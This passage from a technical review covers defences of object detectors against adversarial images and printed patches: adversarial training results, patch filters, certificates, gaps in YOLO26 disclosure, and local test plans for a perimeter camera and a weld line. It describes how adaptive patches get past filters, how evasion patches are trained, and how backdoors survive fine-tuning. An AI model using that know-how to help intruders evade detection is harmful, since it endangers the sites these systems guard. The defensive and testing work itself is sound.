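| Detector | Ordinary training, ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial, hardened ResNet-50 | Adversarial, hardened ConvNeXt-T |
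|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 | 55.4 / 32.4 |
| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 | 53.8 / 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 | 52.0 / 32.0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection head. With the same hardened ResNet-50, three very different heads score within 2.5 points of each other under the class attack. Changing the backbone adds 4.3 to 6.9 points.

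ConvNeXt-T is also better on clean images, so part of that gain doesn't come from robustness. But Faster R-CNN also keeps a larger share of its clean score under attack, up from 52% to 58%. A more controlled test used two copies of ConvNeXt-T that differed only in how researchers had hardened them. The detector built on the copy that resisted attacks better as a classifier scored 32.4 under attack, compared with 29.8 for the other. The head still has some influence, since FCOS scores about four points more than Faster R-CNN under the box attack.

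Attack images also transferred better between hardened detectors that shared a backbone than between those that shared a head. This is a drawback of building on a public hardened backbone, because an attacker can download it too.

Small objects remain a weakness. Under attack, the hardened Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 keeps 55% of its score on the stricter mAP for large objects but only 37% for small ones, where the score falls from 15.0 to 5.6.

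### Fine-tuning on stored attack images

Winter and colleagues tried a simpler method on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. They fine-tuned the public COCO checkpoints on VOC training images that they had attacked in advance. The attacks included OSFD, which distorts a detector's features, and EBAD, which changes labels. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP. "Strong EBAD" uses a budget of 50 colour steps, which visibly distorts the picture.

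| Fine-tuned on | Clean | Strong CAA | Strong EBAD | OSFD made on YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| Strong CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 |
| Strong EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strong EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 |

Training on OSFD images lowers the score on clean images by 2.3 points and raises the score under OSFD from 8.3 to 69.1. Replacing a quarter of those images with strong EBAD images raises the score under EBAD by 11 points and barely lowers the others. Winter and colleagues recommend attacking the whole training set, because mixing in clean images recovers little clean accuracy. The choice is less obvious for Faster R-CNN, where attacking only a quarter of the images with OSFD gave 77.8 on clean images and 58.0 under OSFD, while attacking all of them gave 74.5 and 67.4.

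These gains look far better than those of Li and colleagues, but the tests were easier. The training and test images came from the same few attacks, and Winter and colleagues do not report a fresh white-box attack on the hardened weights. They may have reused images computed on the original checkpoint, and their scores make this more likely. The YOLOv3 trained on OSFD scores 73.9 on mild CAA images, slightly above its 73.5 on clean ones. An attacker with its weights could do at least as well by leaving the image unchanged, so those images no longer work as attacks on this detector.

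The training images were out of date for the same reason. At OSFD's 44 seconds per image, attacking VOC's 5,011 training images once takes about 61 hours on one graphics card. Repeating this in each of the 50 training rounds would take more than 3,000 hours. The detector therefore learned to resist perturbations aimed at its old weights, whereas the min-max formula requires new perturbations as the weights change.

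The results are still useful for a team that fine-tunes a public checkpoint and keeps the copy private, though they no longer apply if the private weights leak. An attacker with only the public checkpoint would produce images similar to those in this test, but might use a method that the team did not train on. When fine-tuned on CAA images, Faster R-CNN scored only 38.0 under OSFD, and YOLOv3 scored 53.0.

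### Training against patches

Image-wide training makes faint changes to every pixel, which prepares a detector poorly for a bright, printed square patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds patches to the training images. Each object has a 50% chance of getting one, at a random position near the middle of its bounding box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to locate the box from the patch.

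The side of the patch is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box. For a person 100 pixels wide and 200 high, that is about 63 pixels, or a fifth of the box's area. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half where the loss has the largest gradients, since changes there do the most harm. It also adds a faint perturbation to the whole image:

$$\delta=\delta_{\text{patch}}\odot M+\delta_{\text{image}}$$

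The mask $M$ is 1 in the chosen squares and 0 elsewhere. On a scale of 0 to 255, colour values can change by up to 64 inside the squares and by up to 4 across the image. PBCAT uses FreeAT and a hardened ResNet-50, as the earlier recipe does.

The image-wide perturbation is essential. Under the patch attack by Thys and colleagues, optimized against each detector's own weights, an ordinary Faster R-CNN scored 37.3 for detecting people. Training with plain square patches alone did not help, giving a score of 35.4. Adding the image-wide perturbation raised the score to 72.8, and choosing squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. Choosing squares this way made a larger difference against AdvTexture, a pattern that covers a person's clothes, raising the score from 24.9 to at least 60.2 (the paper gives both 60.2 and 63.3).

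Results on other detectors are mixed. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's score under the patch attack from 2.4 to 56.3, but FCOS's only from 53.9 to 58.0. Image-wide training without patches lowered FCOS's score to 29.9, so hardening a detector against one type of attack can make it more vulnerable to another.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also ran their hardened Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in adversarial clothing. It detected the people in most frames, while the ordinary version often missed them, but the paper gives no rates. They argue that digital tests are enough because patches usually work less well in front of a camera. Digital tests are reasonable for comparing defences, but an operator cannot learn from them how often the hardened detector would miss someone.

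### Finding and removing patches

A patch filter does not require retraining the detector. SAC uses a separate network to mark the pixels of a patch, then completes the patch's shape and covers it before the image reaches the detector. LGS smooths areas with unusually sharp colour changes, and Jedi looks for areas with high entropy (unpredictable detail). NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not look like normal image content.

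Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such filters on 11 detectors, with 94 patches from 13 attacks. Without a filter, the detectors' average precision for people had a mean of 30.7. NutNet raised it to 76.5, PAD to 76.1 and NAPGuard to 75.9. They differ more in speed. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image, too slow for video. NutNet takes about 71 ms and SAC, the fastest, about 44 ms, both too slow for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 ms.

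Filters can also make detection worse. YOLOv7 scored 65.1 under these patches without a filter, but 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender, another generative filter. In photographs of printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

Several filters learn from example patches and fail on unfamiliar ones. SAC scored 4.2 against AdvCloak, a patch type absent from its training data. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, which also lacked AdvCloak, it scored 71.3. This supports their view that training on varied patches matters.

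All of these patches were optimized to fool the detector alone. An adaptive attacker who knows about the filter optimizes the patch to get past both the filter and the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such attacks can bypass many filters, including SAC, while PAD stayed fairly robust. They attribute this to PAD's large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimize. PAD may therefore have seemed robust only because the attack was too weak, as it was for AARD.

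Li, Zhu and colleagues report results for adaptive attacks. The table lists them with Zheng and colleagues' results for non-adaptive patches. All the results are for detecting people with Faster R-CNN. AdvCaT, another clothing pattern, resembles camouflage.

| Defence | Non-adaptive patches | Adaptive patch | Adaptive AdvTexture | Adaptive AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
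| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Image-wide adversarial training | – | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | – | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The two studies used different patches and test images, so small differences between their results mean little. But LGS and NAPGuard, which do best against non-adaptive patches, do worse than SAC and Jedi against an adaptive one, where LGS scores lower than no defence. Every filter fails against the clothing patterns, because removing the pattern also removes most of the person from view. SAC and Jedi score higher than image-wide training against the adaptive patch, so the study's claim that this training beats all the filters holds only for clothing.

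### What a certificate promises

Certified defences aim to end this contest between attack and defence with a proof. A certificate concerns one object in one image. It promises that no patch within stated limits can hide that object from the defended detector, whatever the pattern. In symbols, if $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed patches and positions and $D$ is the defended detector, the certificate for object $o$ in image $x$ states

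$$\text{for every } a\in\mathcal{A}:\quad D(a(x))\ \text{still reports } o$$

The two best-known versions differ in how they report the object. DetectorGuard runs a robust classifier over every part of the image to estimate where objects are, and raises an alarm if it finds an object that none of the detector's boxes accounts for. Its guarantee is therefore either a detection or an alarm, and a vehicle using it still needs a way to respond to alarms.

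ObjectSeeker covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each covered copy. At least one copy hides the patch completely, so the boxes found in that copy do not depend on the patch's pattern. If enough of the object is still visible there, the detector finds it despite the attack. The box may be imprecise because the cover may hide part of the object.

The guarantee holds only for the number and size of patches the defender fixes in advance, so it does not extend to a larger patch or a full costume. It covers attacks that hide objects, but not attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there. The proof also fails for many objects, which therefore get no certificate. Researchers check certificates on labelled test images, so an operator cannot use a high certified score to determine whether the next frame is safe.

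Zheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 against one patch made with the T-SEA method. It scored 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 87.4 with NutNet, compared with 32.2 with no defence. NutNet scored much higher, but these figures are for one known attack and don't measure how many objects each certificate covers. The computation ObjectSeeker needs also rises exponentially with the number of patches it has to allow for.

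Certificates for image-wide perturbations exist too. One method adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the median of the resulting boxes. Li and colleagues note that such guarantees hold only for very small perturbations.

### Hardened checkpoints available now

Li and colleagues have published trained checkpoints with their code. Their hardened COCO detectors are Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR. The PBCAT paper also points to public code but does not mention released weights. Winter and colleagues promise only the code for their metrics.

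Hardening does not change a detector's structure, so a hardened detector runs at the same speed as the original. With ConvNeXt-T, the three detectors process 20 to 25 images per second on an RTX 3090 graphics card. Li and colleagues also moved some computation from the head to the backbone, which slightly improved accuracy and speed. Their modified Faster R-CNN scores 56.5 on clean images and 33.3 under the class attack, and processes 25.6 images per second.

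Hardening lowers clean accuracy. Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 drops from 62.2 to 49.3, or from 40.5 to 29.9 on the stricter mAP. If scores averaged over images, about a third of all images would have to be under white-box attack before the hardened version scored higher overall. Few systems face that many attacks. The owner of a system that guards against intruders may still prefer the hardened version, because the few attacked images are the ones that matter most to them.

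Training a new detector with the published recipe takes 26 to 34 hours on eight RTX 3090 cards, and PBCAT takes 38 to 48. Both must start from a hardened backbone. These exist for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, but Li, Zhu and colleagues found none for the custom backbones in current YOLO models, so they left YOLO out of their tests. Someone would first have to harden a YOLO backbone on ImageNet, which takes three or four times as much compute as ordinary pre-training. Until then, YOLO users can fine-tune on stored attack images or add a patch filter, but neither has been shown to withstand an attacker who has the final weights and knows the defence.

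## The evidence and tests needed to choose a detector

Whether a hardened detector is worth its lower accuracy depends on who might attack it and how. A publisher can't know this for every user, but it can say how it made the weights, how to verify the file and which attacks it has tested the detector against. Most of this information is missing even for one of the best-known detectors, so a team choosing a detector has to work out which published results apply to its case and run its own tests for whatever those results don't cover.

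### What publishers disclose

The YOLO26 documentation by Jocher and colleagues covers accuracy and speed in detail. The table shows what the documentation and Ultralytics' security policy contained on 4 December 2026.

| Item | What Ultralytics publishes for YOLO26 |
|---|---|
| Training data | COCO, with 80 classes, for the detection models |
| Training settings | A separate guide to the full settings |
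| File format | .pt files, which use pickle |
| Clean accuracy | COCO scores for five model sizes, with and without NMS |
| Hashes or signatures for the weights | None |
| Contact for vulnerabilities | An email address, a form and private reporting |
| Tests with altered images or patches | None |
| Backdoor tests | None |

Ultralytics' security policy lists several certificates and audits, but they concern the company and its services, and none would show whether a printed patch hides a person from YOLO26. The company has an ISO 27001 certificate for its security management, which covers both the YOLO models and its online platform. It also has a SOC 2 Type I report, in which an outside examiner assesses the design of a company's controls but doesn't follow them over time. The penetration tests target the platform, and Ultralytics describes its review against US health-data rules as a self-assessment.

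The YOLO26 paper presents the head without non-maximum suppression (NMS) as the default, but in the documentation Jocher and colleagues now give the dense head with NMS as the default for prediction, validation and export. A team that wants to avoid NMS has to set `nms=False`, which lowers mAP by 0.6 to 0.8 points. The published speeds are for the head without NMS, while the headline accuracy is for the head with it, so together they do not describe the performance of either head.

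Among other publishers, LibreYOLO gives a fingerprint for its copy of DETR, and NVIDIA describes the data behind its Grounding DINO. YOLOX's *Security Policy* covers reports about code, dependencies and insecure settings, but does not list tampered weights among the problems its developers monitor. YOLOv7's developers never answered Trail of Bits' reports. Trail of Bits stresses that YOLOv7 is an academic prototype that nobody should expect to be ready for production, yet businesses use it.

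The software that runs a detector may come from a different publisher than the model. The ultralytics package also runs RT-DETR and YOLO-World, so the December 2024 compromise of the package threatened people who used it to run those models. Ultralytics publishes no YOLOv7 weights, so anyone running YOLOv7 through its package needs an exported file from elsewhere and has to trust whoever made it.

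### What to settle before comparing detectors

A team choosing a detector should first identify the likely attackers. An intruder, a dishonest customer and someone who uploads a malicious checkpoint have different goals, and a detector that resists one may offer no protection against the others. Estimating how much an attacker stands to gain also helps, because someone might spend a week developing an adversarial patch to burgle a warehouse but would hardly do so to avoid a shop's visitor counter.

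The next step is to list everything that attacker can access. Crighton and colleagues' review of YOLOv7 is a good model. They divide the system into zones, such as the internet, the training network and the deployment network, and note what passes between them and whether anything checks the sender's identity. Inspecting only the initial weights would miss five other kinds of file that, according to the review, the training scripts may load: the model configuration, a checkpoint for resuming training, the training settings, the dataset description and a cache of labels.

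This exercise can also show that an attacker has more access than expected. If a camera sends unencrypted video, someone on the network may be able to alter pixels without standing in front of the lens. A hosted detector may let customers control settings as well as images. The example request in the YOLO26 documentation includes the confidence threshold, the overlap threshold and the image size. If the server accepts any values, a customer could lower the confidence threshold and enlarge the image to send far more candidates to NMS, without needing an adversarial image. The operator should lock these settings or limit their range.

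The team then has to decide which failures cause harm and how to define them. A burglar alarm fails if no frame of an intrusion triggers it, and a counting system fails if the total is wrong. A sorting machine may need the right label but tolerate a loose box. This decision determines which published results are relevant, because papers define success for their own purposes. Winter and colleagues note that the EBAD attack counts a mislabelled object as a success if the box reaches an IoU of 0.3, while the ASC attack uses 0.5 and a different confidence threshold for each detector.

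Looking for published results is useful only after that. A result fits well if it matches the checkpoint, the attacker's access, the type of failure and the operating threshold, but few match on all four. For example, Liang and colleagues tested patches on YOLO26s at a confidence threshold of 0.5, but the live demo in the YOLO26 documentation starts at 0.25. Their results show that the threshold greatly changes the failure rate. Any mismatch goes on the list of things to test locally.

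### Why one robustness score cannot rank detectors

A single score would depend on choices unrelated to the detector, such as the set of test images. The next table gives the patch success rates that Liang and colleagues measured for two detectors on each of their image sources. The rates count only people whom the detector still found behind a plain grey square.

| Test images | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
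|---|---|---|
| COCO | 66.1 | 63.0 |
| PASCAL VOC | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| AdvT-Shirt | 100.0 | 75.6 |
| Waymo | 38.7 | 80.4 |

RT-DETRv2 looks much safer on AdvT-Shirt, which shows people in patterned shirts, and YOLO26s looks much safer on Waymo's street scenes. The 24-point gap on AdvT-Shirt is probably real, even though that set has only 41 images. The differences on COCO and VOC are small enough to be chance, since each set has at most 155 images. The better choice depends on where the camera is, which an average over all four sets would hide.

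The type of failure matters just as much. Winter and colleagues separate errors of position from errors of naming with two measures. The first, $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, is average precision with all classes merged into one, so wrong labels don't count. The second is the classification success ratio:

$$\mathrm{CSR}=\frac{\text{objects found with the correct label}}{\text{all real objects}}$$

EBAD, a mislabelling attack, lowers YOLOv3's $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ by 19.5% and its CSR by 51.0%, while OSFD lowers them by 93.5% and 70.2%. An alarm that responds to any object would therefore suffer far less from EBAD than a machine that sorts objects by type. The $\mathrm{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ and CSR results for Mask R-CNN are unusable because the paper reports identical numbers for FCOS, even though the two detectors lose very different amounts of mAP.

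Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining the results of several attacks into one score by taking either the mean or the worst result. The worst result is the safer summary because adding weak attacks can change the mean without providing more evidence about a capable attacker. Suppose detector A scores 10 under one strong attack and 50 under each of four weak ones, while detector B scores 30 under the strong attack and 40 under each weak one. A has the higher mean, 42 against 38, but B has the better worst result. Adding more weak attacks would increase A's lead. Even the worst result overstates a detector's robustness if none of the attacks suits that detector.

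The attacker's access can also reverse a ranking. The small YOLOv3 performed worst against attackers who had its weights and best against those who didn't. A short table of results for the threats a team faces is therefore more useful to it than a single score.

### A local test for a small team

The test needs the final detector, the public model it was fine-tuned from, a labelled set of images from the intended site and one graphics card. The team should test the detector with the same resizing, thresholds and exported file that it will use in deployment. Nguyen and colleagues warn that libraries supply different weights for the same design and sometimes update them, so the team should also record the software versions and a hash of the weights.

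| Test | Compare with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | The publisher's score | Errors in setup, and some tampering |
| Random noise | Clean images | Harm from any disturbance |
| Grey square | Clean images | Harm from covering part of an object |
| White-box attack on the final weights | Random noise | Damage if the weights leak |
| Attack made on the public parent | Random noise | Damage from an attacker with only the public file |
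| Patch trained on the final weights | Grey square | Risk from someone in front of the camera |
| Flood of candidate boxes | Normal running time | Risk of missed deadlines |

A clean baseline requires two test runs. The first repeats the publisher's COCO test on the downloaded checkpoint, which Ultralytics provides as a one-line command. YOLO26s should score about 48.6 with NMS and 47.8 without it. A clearly lower score suggests a wrong setting or an altered file, though a matching score does not rule out a backdoor. The second run measures the fine-tuned detector on the team's own images. With 400 people or objects, a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, small enough to detect large differences.

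The noise control uses the same perturbation budget as the attacks. If noise lowers mAP by 5% and an attack lowers it by 8%, the attack has added only three percentage points to the drop. The grey square is the equivalent control for patches, and it should have the same size and position as the patch.

For the white-box attack, projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 is a reasonable start. The team should try the class, box and objectness losses separately and together, and keep adding steps until the score stops falling. It can then check that the attack works. The score should fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, and it should be close to zero when the budget is large enough to destroy the picture. Images made on another detector should never do more damage than images made on the target. If any of these checks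 fails, the low damage is due to a faulty attack and is little evidence that the detector is robust. Saving the images as PNG files avoids JPEG compression, which can weaken a perturbation.

The transfer test uses the same images but computes the attack on the public parent. A parent trained on COCO has no class for a weld crack, so an attack that needs correct labels may not be usable. OSFD avoids this problem because it distorts features without using labels. The difference between the transfer and white-box results shows how much protection the team gets from keeping its weights private. The team loses that protection if someone steals a camera that contains the model file.

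Liang and colleagues have published code for training a patch. It starts with a 160-by-160-pixel square and trains it for 500 passes over 1,324 photographs, or 662,000 image evaluations. At an assumed 50 images per second, that would take under four hours. Larger patches generally did more damage in their tests, so the team choosing the detector should use the largest size that someone could plausibly wear or carry. It should count missing boxes and misplaced boxes separately. It should then print the patch and film it, because the published code only pastes patches onto photographs.

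A team can run a rough latency test without an attack by lowering the confidence threshold to almost zero. This sends nearly every candidate to NMS and shows how slow that step can get on the team's own device. The estimate is pessimistic, since an attacker may not be able to raise every score. The acceptable delay depends on the task. Nguyen and colleagues cite a need for at least ten frames per second to monitor traffic, but only two or three to watch people walk through an area. A detector that takes 213 ms per frame under attack, as YOLOv5s did on one small device, is therefore too slow to monitor traffic but fast enough to watch pedestrians. If the system runs a tracker after the detector, the measurement has to include the tracker too.

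All of these results, including the noise, need a breakdown by object size. With a 60-degree lens and an image 640 pixels wide, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide counts as "small" in COCO beyond about 16 m. If the fence is 30 m away, the relevant score is the one for small objects.

### Tools and their limits

Much published attack code stops working within a few years. Nguyen and colleagues had to leave out many methods because the code was outdated or poorly documented, and some developers did not reply to their questions. The following tools cover most of the tests above.

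| Tool | Use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| MMDetection | Runs many detectors in one framework | Some published attacks need an older version |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Ready-made attacks, including the patch attack DPatch | Short runs can make a detector look safe |
| Patch code by Liang and colleagues | Trains patches and runs the grey-square control | Digital patches, with one person per image |
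| OSFD | Tests transfer from the public parent | Slow, and tied to an older MMDetection |
| pip-audit | Finds known vulnerabilities in Python packages | Misses malicious code that nobody has reported |
| fickling | Inspects pickle files | Can't detect a backdoor in the weights |

Testing an attack for only a few steps can understate a detector's vulnerability. Nguyen and colleagues ran DPatch from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for ten steps and lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by only 6.4%. DPatch normally needs between 1,000 and 20,000 steps, and its success also depends on where the patch is placed. Ten steps are a fair test of an attacker who must quickly compute a new patch for each image, but an attacker who prints one patch in advance can run the attack for hours.

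### A perimeter camera and people who want to evade it

A company might want a camera to raise an alarm when someone crosses its fence at night. Intruders can choose their clothes and carry a printed pattern, and they may guess which public detector the company uses. They can't alter the video if the connection is encrypted. The harmful failure is an intruder getting all the way across without setting off the alarm.

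The closest published evidence is the patch comparison by Liang and colleagues. At a confidence threshold of 0.1, the Tiny version of Grounding DINO resisted patches far better than YOLO26s and RT-DETRv2. Grounding DINO Tiny is therefore worth testing here, although it has 18 times as many parameters as YOLO26s. A site that needs only three frames per second may be able to run it on a server.

A low threshold is useful only if the guards will tolerate the false alarms. Three frames per second is 259,200 frames a day, so even one false detection in every 100,000 frames would cause two or three false alarms a day. The company should record several ordinary nights, including some with rain and animals, and find the lowest threshold for each detector at which the guards accept the number of false alarms. It should compare the detectors at those thresholds rather than at the ones in the papers.

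The main test is to film people crossing with a patch trained on the final detector, and to count missed crossings instead of missed frames. When Huang and colleagues filmed their garments, YOLOv5n detected a walking person wearing the best pattern in about 36% of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of missing that person in all 15 frames of a five-second crossing would be 0.1%. The detector found a sneaking person in only 7.5% of frames, which would raise that chance to 31%. Because neighbouring frames look alike, the real chances could be much higher, and only a filmed test can measure them.

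Even if the detector catches all sixty filmed crossings, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. The crossings should include slow movement, the far end of the fence and poor light. If the detector misses people, a hardened model checkpoint or a patch filter is worth testing. A motion or heat sensor may be a better investment, because a pattern made to fool the detector has no particular effect on such a sensor.

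### An inspection line built on third-party weights

A factory that checks welds has nearly the opposite problem. It owns the cameras, receives no images from outsiders, and inspects parts that nobody is trying to hide. The most likely attacker is someone who uploaded the checkpoint or tampered with a package, and who may not know the factory exists. Malicious code could spread from the inspection computer to the rest of the plant, and a backdoor could let defective parts pass inspection.

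Suppose the factory can either fine-tune an official COCO checkpoint or use a ready-made weld detector from an unknown uploader. In a trial, the fine-tuned checkpoint finds 92% of defects and the ready-made detector finds 94%. If the line produces 50 defective parts a day, the first would miss four and the second three. The factory would have to trust a stranger's weights to catch one more defect a day. More training images would probably close that gap with less risk.

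The factory should therefore start by checking the file's source, recording its hash, loading it in isolation and pinning packages. After fine-tuning, it should compare the exported model with the original on the same images and check the results for the smallest defects. If it has to use the stranger's weights, a backdoor scan adds some evidence. Fine-tuning on the factory's own defect classes does not reliably remove a backdoor. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network for US traffic signs, and it still cut accuracy by about 25% after they retrained the network for Swedish signs. Retraining from a trusted backbone avoids this risk.

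The factory can postpone patch tests unless outside suppliers provide the parts. A supplier who gets paid for every part that passes inspection has a reason to mark defective parts with a pattern that hides the flaw.

| Check | Perimeter camera | Inspection line |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source, hash and isolated loading | Required | First priority |
| Patch trained on the final detector | First priority, with filming | Only if suppliers could gain |
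| Results by object size | For distant people | For small defects |
| White-box attack with altered pixels | Low priority if the video is secure | Low priority |
| Latency | With crowds and patches in view | At normal belt speed |
| Backdoor scan | Low priority with official weights | Useful with unofficial weights |

### Official guidance and legal duties

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, gives teams a common vocabulary for such decisions. It sorts attacks on predictive systems, which include object detectors, into evasion attacks (including altered images and patches), poisoning attacks (including backdoors) and privacy attacks. It also classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities, so teams can use it as a checklist when they start choosing a detector. Its use is voluntary, and it sets no pass mark.

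Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets duties only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which together cover most of the attacks on a reused detector. The article doesn't specify which attacks to test, what perturbation budget to use or what minimum score to reach, so providers have to justify their own choice of tests.

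The duty falls on the provider of the finished system, who can't meet it by citing a public checkpoint. Whether a detector counts as high-risk depends on its use. A detector used as a safety component in road traffic management can qualify, but one used for ordinary weld inspection or in a camera that only detects people probably does not. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.
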